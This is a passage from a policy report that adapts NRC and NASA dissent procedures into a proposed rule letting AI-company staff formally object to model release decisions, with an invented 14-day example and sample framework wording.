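These periods total 135 business days, or about six months, but they are goals, and the agency can extend them. The panel's advice doesn't bind the director, so the filer gets an independent review but no independent decision until the appeal. After the director decides, employees, but not contractors, have 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

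Filing an objection doesn't automatically pause work, but senior officials should act "as appropriate" if it suggests an immediate danger to the public or bears on a decision pending before the commissioners. Filers must still carry out tasks that follow from a decision they dispute.

The NRC keeps each case file for 30 years. Filers can ask for their file to become public when the case closes, but managers decide what to release and can remove the filer's name. The agency's weekly report includes a short summary of each public case.

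The NRC has a separate procedure, called non-concurrence, for documents still in draft. An employee who helps write or review a document can use it to record a formal disagreement before the agency settles its position. That employee's situation is closer to that of an AI evaluator before a release.

### NASA's formal dissent

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators recommended an independent authority over technical requirements. NASA now gives that role to selected engineering, safety and medical officials whose funding doesn't come from the projects they check.

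In its governance handbook, NASA (2023) gives any team member three choices about a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The dissenter needs a clear rationale and must ask for the formal process. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their competing recommendations, then present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal level by level, up to the head of the agency. An official who rejects the dissent must explain why to both the dissenter and higher management.

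NASA doesn't set fixed deadlines for these steps. The directors of its research and flight centres can ask for a faster hearing, an option NASA (2020) added partly to stop dissents from lingering. NASA also told each centre to keep a list of dissents and their status. It rejected a proposal to let the centres settle dissents themselves because staff would have lost the right to appeal beyond their centre.

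In December 2024, NASA issued project rules, with a one-year term, that required notice to at least two levels of management above the original decision. When an independent official disagreed with a project manager, the two were to settle the dispute "whenever possible" before the work went ahead. The manager could still "proceed at risk" but had to tell the next level up. NASA's steps don't include telling the public.

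### How often staff use them, and what happens

Few of the NRC's several thousand staff file formal objections. An NRC poster charts non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25 a year. The number could be low because managers settle most disagreements informally or because employees are afraid to file.

There don't appear to be published figures on how often objections change decisions at NASA or the NRC. NASA's old training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, claim "numerous examples" of dissents that led to changes but don't count them. A researcher could count the outcomes in the NRC's public case files, but the sample would be skewed because filers and managers both influence which files become public.

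Evidence on retaliation is also incomplete. In 2018, the NRC studied reprisals against staff who raised concerns. It lists the study among its reasons for revising the directive but doesn't give the results, so the study would be worth reading before drafting a rule. Separately, the NRC collected complaints about its objection procedures and recommended fixes for the most common ones. Improving the procedures was still on the agenda at a June 2025 workshop of former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

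NASA's experience with Starliner shows that a formal path for objections isn't enough. The Boeing capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024, and they were stuck there for about nine months. NASA's investigation, quoted in Roberto (2026), found that leaders at the agency and Boeing had communicated "a posture of risk acceptance" that divided the team. According to Scientific American, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware.

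The Starliner dispute also showed why timing matters. The Space Review reported that while staff were debating whether the capsule could safely bring the astronauts home, officials said there was nothing to dissent from because NASA hadn't yet reached a consensus. An AI company should therefore let staff object to a draft determination. If they can object only to the final decision, they may not get the chance until the day before release.

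### Where the rule belongs in a framework

METR's example framework for developers is a useful place to start because it is in the public domain and any company can copy it. An objection rule touches four of its headings: defining responsibilities, promoting a healthy risk culture, record keeping and public documentation. It would be better to write the whole rule under defining responsibilities, since staff could easily miss a rule scattered across four sections. METR says the example doesn't represent its recommendations and that it doesn't believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a drafter who borrows the structure should still check the substance.

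### Who may object

A sensible rule would let anyone with access to the evidence behind a decision object to it. The people who ran the tests know the evidence best, but limiting the procedure to them would exclude, for example, a security engineer who knows that the safeguards are weak. Opening it to everyone at a company as large as Amazon would invite objections from people who have never seen the results.

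An objection provision should cover contractors, whom California's whistleblower protections for AI staff leave out. Outside evaluators have their own employers and can sometimes publish their findings, so they may not need the full procedure. The company should still put their written disagreements in the same file as staff objections and reply to them.

An objector should identify the disputed decision, give the evidence, and state what would settle the matter, such as three more days of testing. NASA's old slides rule out complaints such as "The other alternative is better", which keeps personal preferences out of the system. An AI company should apply that rule loosely and ask for reasons rather than proof, because a junior evaluator may not know whether a worry is serious enough.

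A formal channel could discourage informal discussion. A manager might tell a worried evaluator to fill in the form instead of discussing the problem, and colleagues might take a filing as an insult. The NRC tells staff to discuss differing views with their supervisors regularly and expects this to resolve most issues. An AI company should also tell staff to talk to their managers first, but allow only a day or two for this when a release is close, and let people skip it if they have reason to fear their manager.

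### Named or anonymous

Anonymous objections protect evaluators best, and California already requires large developers to accept anonymous reports of serious danger. Technical disputes are harder to settle anonymously because reviewers need to ask questions.

The NRC doesn't accept anonymous filings under this procedure, but it allows confidential ones. A manager or the program manager submits the objection as a surrogate and passes questions back and forth. The NRC warns filers that this may not always protect their identity. At an AI company, the surrogate should come from outside the evaluator's management chain.

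Two other NRC rules are worth copying. Panels shouldn't consider the filer's qualifications or motives, so the review stays on the disputed test. Managers must also make sure that an objection doesn't count against anyone in performance reviews.

### Who reviews the objection

The reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to judge the dispute and enough independence to say that a senior colleague is wrong. Few people at an AI company have both. A three-person panel like the NRC's would spread the responsibility, but it could take a week just to find its members.

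A faster arrangement is to have one senior person reply after consulting one independent expert. The senior person must be someone who neither made the decision nor reports to anyone who did. If the chief executive made the decision, a board member has to reply. The expert can come from another team or from outside the company, as the NRC allows for specialised questions. A company with only two or three safety testers would almost certainly need an outside expert.

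This arrangement is weaker than a panel in that the senior person chooses the expert. The company could let the objector suggest names, as the NRC does.

### Whether filing delays the release

The best option is to hold the release until the company has replied to the objection in writing. Without a hold, the company may answer only after the model is public. If the release had to wait until the objector was satisfied, one employee could block it indefinitely, whereas a written reply lets the company explain why its decision stands and go ahead. To prevent repeated objections from having the same effect as a veto, the company can refuse to reconsider an issue without significant new information, as the NRC does.

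Even a few days' delay can matter when a rival is about to launch a similar model, and executives will worry about objections filed the night before a launch. They can reduce the risk of late objections by showing staff the draft determination earlier. METR's example includes lighter tests at each doubling of effective computing power, after each stage of later training, and before new teams get access to the model. Staff could object at any of these points, weeks or months before a launch.

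NASA's option of proceeding at risk makes sense for steps the company can undo, such as giving a few trusted testers access, but not for publishing a model's weights, because nobody can take them back.

### The deadline for an answer

The NRC's 135 business days would be longer than most disputes over a release, and NASA's lack of a fixed limit would leave an evaluator unsure when to expect a decision. Five working days is a reasonable target for one disputed evaluation because it allows time to repeat a test, though not to design a new one.

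The deadline for replying to an objection can be flexible if the release has to wait for the reply, because a slow reply then delays the company's own launch. A flexible deadline also reduces the legal risk of putting the rule in a published framework. Objections raised after release need a firm deadline, because a slow reply no longer delays the launch.

NASA argued in its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* that writing up a dispute jointly speeds up the decision at the next level. An AI company could ask both sides for a single page of agreed facts on the first day.

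### How long to keep the record

The NRC's 30 years is a sensible period for a model whose weights are released, because they can circulate for decades. A shorter period, such as five years after the company withdraws the model, would work for one that runs only on the company's own servers.

Written dissent should worry a company's lawyers most when the company rejected a warning that proved correct. But the file would also contain the company's reasons and the expert's view, which would help the company defend an honest mistake. The NRC limits the harm such files can do by asking filers to leave out names and derogatory remarks, and by sending accusations of misconduct to its inspector general.

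### What to publish

The board should get the full objection and reply. The public needs to know only how many objections staff made to each release, which risks they concerned, and whether any changed the decision. None of this reveals a dangerous test question or a weakness in the safeguards. The company should let the objector check the wording for identifying details, but neither the objector nor their manager should be able to suppress the fact that someone objected.

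A yearly total would protect identities better than a report on each release, but readers couldn't connect an objection to a model. A report on each release should also say when there were no objections, since otherwise readers can't tell whether there were none or the company chose not to disclose them. Journalists may treat a company with five objections as more dangerous than one with none, even if its staff are just less afraid to speak. Publishing the outcomes of objections as well as their number would reduce this risk, though probably not remove it.

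### An objection with 14 days to go

In this invented case, day 0 is a Monday and a release is due on day 14. On day 3, a biological-risk evaluator objects to a draft finding that the model is below the company's threshold.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0, Monday | The testing team circulates its draft finding. |
| 1 and 2 | The evaluator tells the team lead that testers gave up too early. The lead disagrees. |
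| 3, Thursday | The evaluator files a one-page objection and asks for three more days of testing with better tools. The company logs it and puts the release on hold until someone replies. |
| 4, Friday | The head of security, who had no part in the finding, brings in an outside biologist. The evaluator and the lead write down the facts they agree on. |
| 7 to 9 | A tester from another team repeats the evaluation with the better tools, and the biologist reviews the results. |
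| 10, Thursday | On the fifth working day, the head of security replies in writing. The score rose from 31% to 34%, the biologist doesn't think this would help an amateur much, and the finding stands. |
| 11, Friday | The board receives the objection and the reply. The evaluator adds a paragraph explaining why they still disagree. |
| 14, Monday | The company releases the model on time and publishes a note in its safety report. |

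The note could read: "One staff member objected to our finding on biological risk because they thought we had tested too little. We ran further tests, which did not change the finding, and informed our board before release."

If the score had risen to 60%, the company might have changed its finding and added safeguards before release. That would probably have delayed the launch, but because of the test results rather than the objection. If the evaluator had waited until day 11 to file, five working days would have ended on day 18, so the objection itself could have delayed the launch by up to four days.

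### Sample wording

The following 120 words would earn a "yes" on all five questions:

> Any employee or contractor with access to the evidence may object in writing to a draft or final capability determination or deployment decision, and need not allege misconduct. The company will protect objectors from retaliation and, on request, conceal their names. A senior person who did not make the decision, and does not report to anyone who did, will consult an independent expert and reply with reasons, normally within five working days. The company will not release the model until the objector has received the reply and the board has received both the objection and the reply. The company will keep both documents for thirty years. Its public report on the model will state how many objections it received, about which risks, and whether any changed the decision.

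A company that didn't want to adopt the whole paragraph could begin by opening a route it already describes in its framework.

| Company | Smallest change to the current text |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Name the "appropriate governance function" and let employees use the "escalation procedures" to dispute any determination, including a finding that a model has reached no level. |
| Meta | Add disagreement with a risk threshold or release decision to the planned reporting protocol, and send such reports to the board as well as to the two officials. |
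| xAI | Extend "employee escalation" from incidents to disputed risk assessments, and name the person who replies. |
| Microsoft | State that "concerns" include disagreement with a capability score, and send them to the Executive Officers before they approve a release. |
| Amazon | Require testers to report any result that a member of the team believes exceeds a threshold, even if the rest of the team disagrees. |

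These changes would get an objection to someone with authority. Each company would still need the sample's sentence about holding the release, because otherwise the reply could come too late to affect it. Each would also need the sample's last sentence, so that the public learns of the objection.
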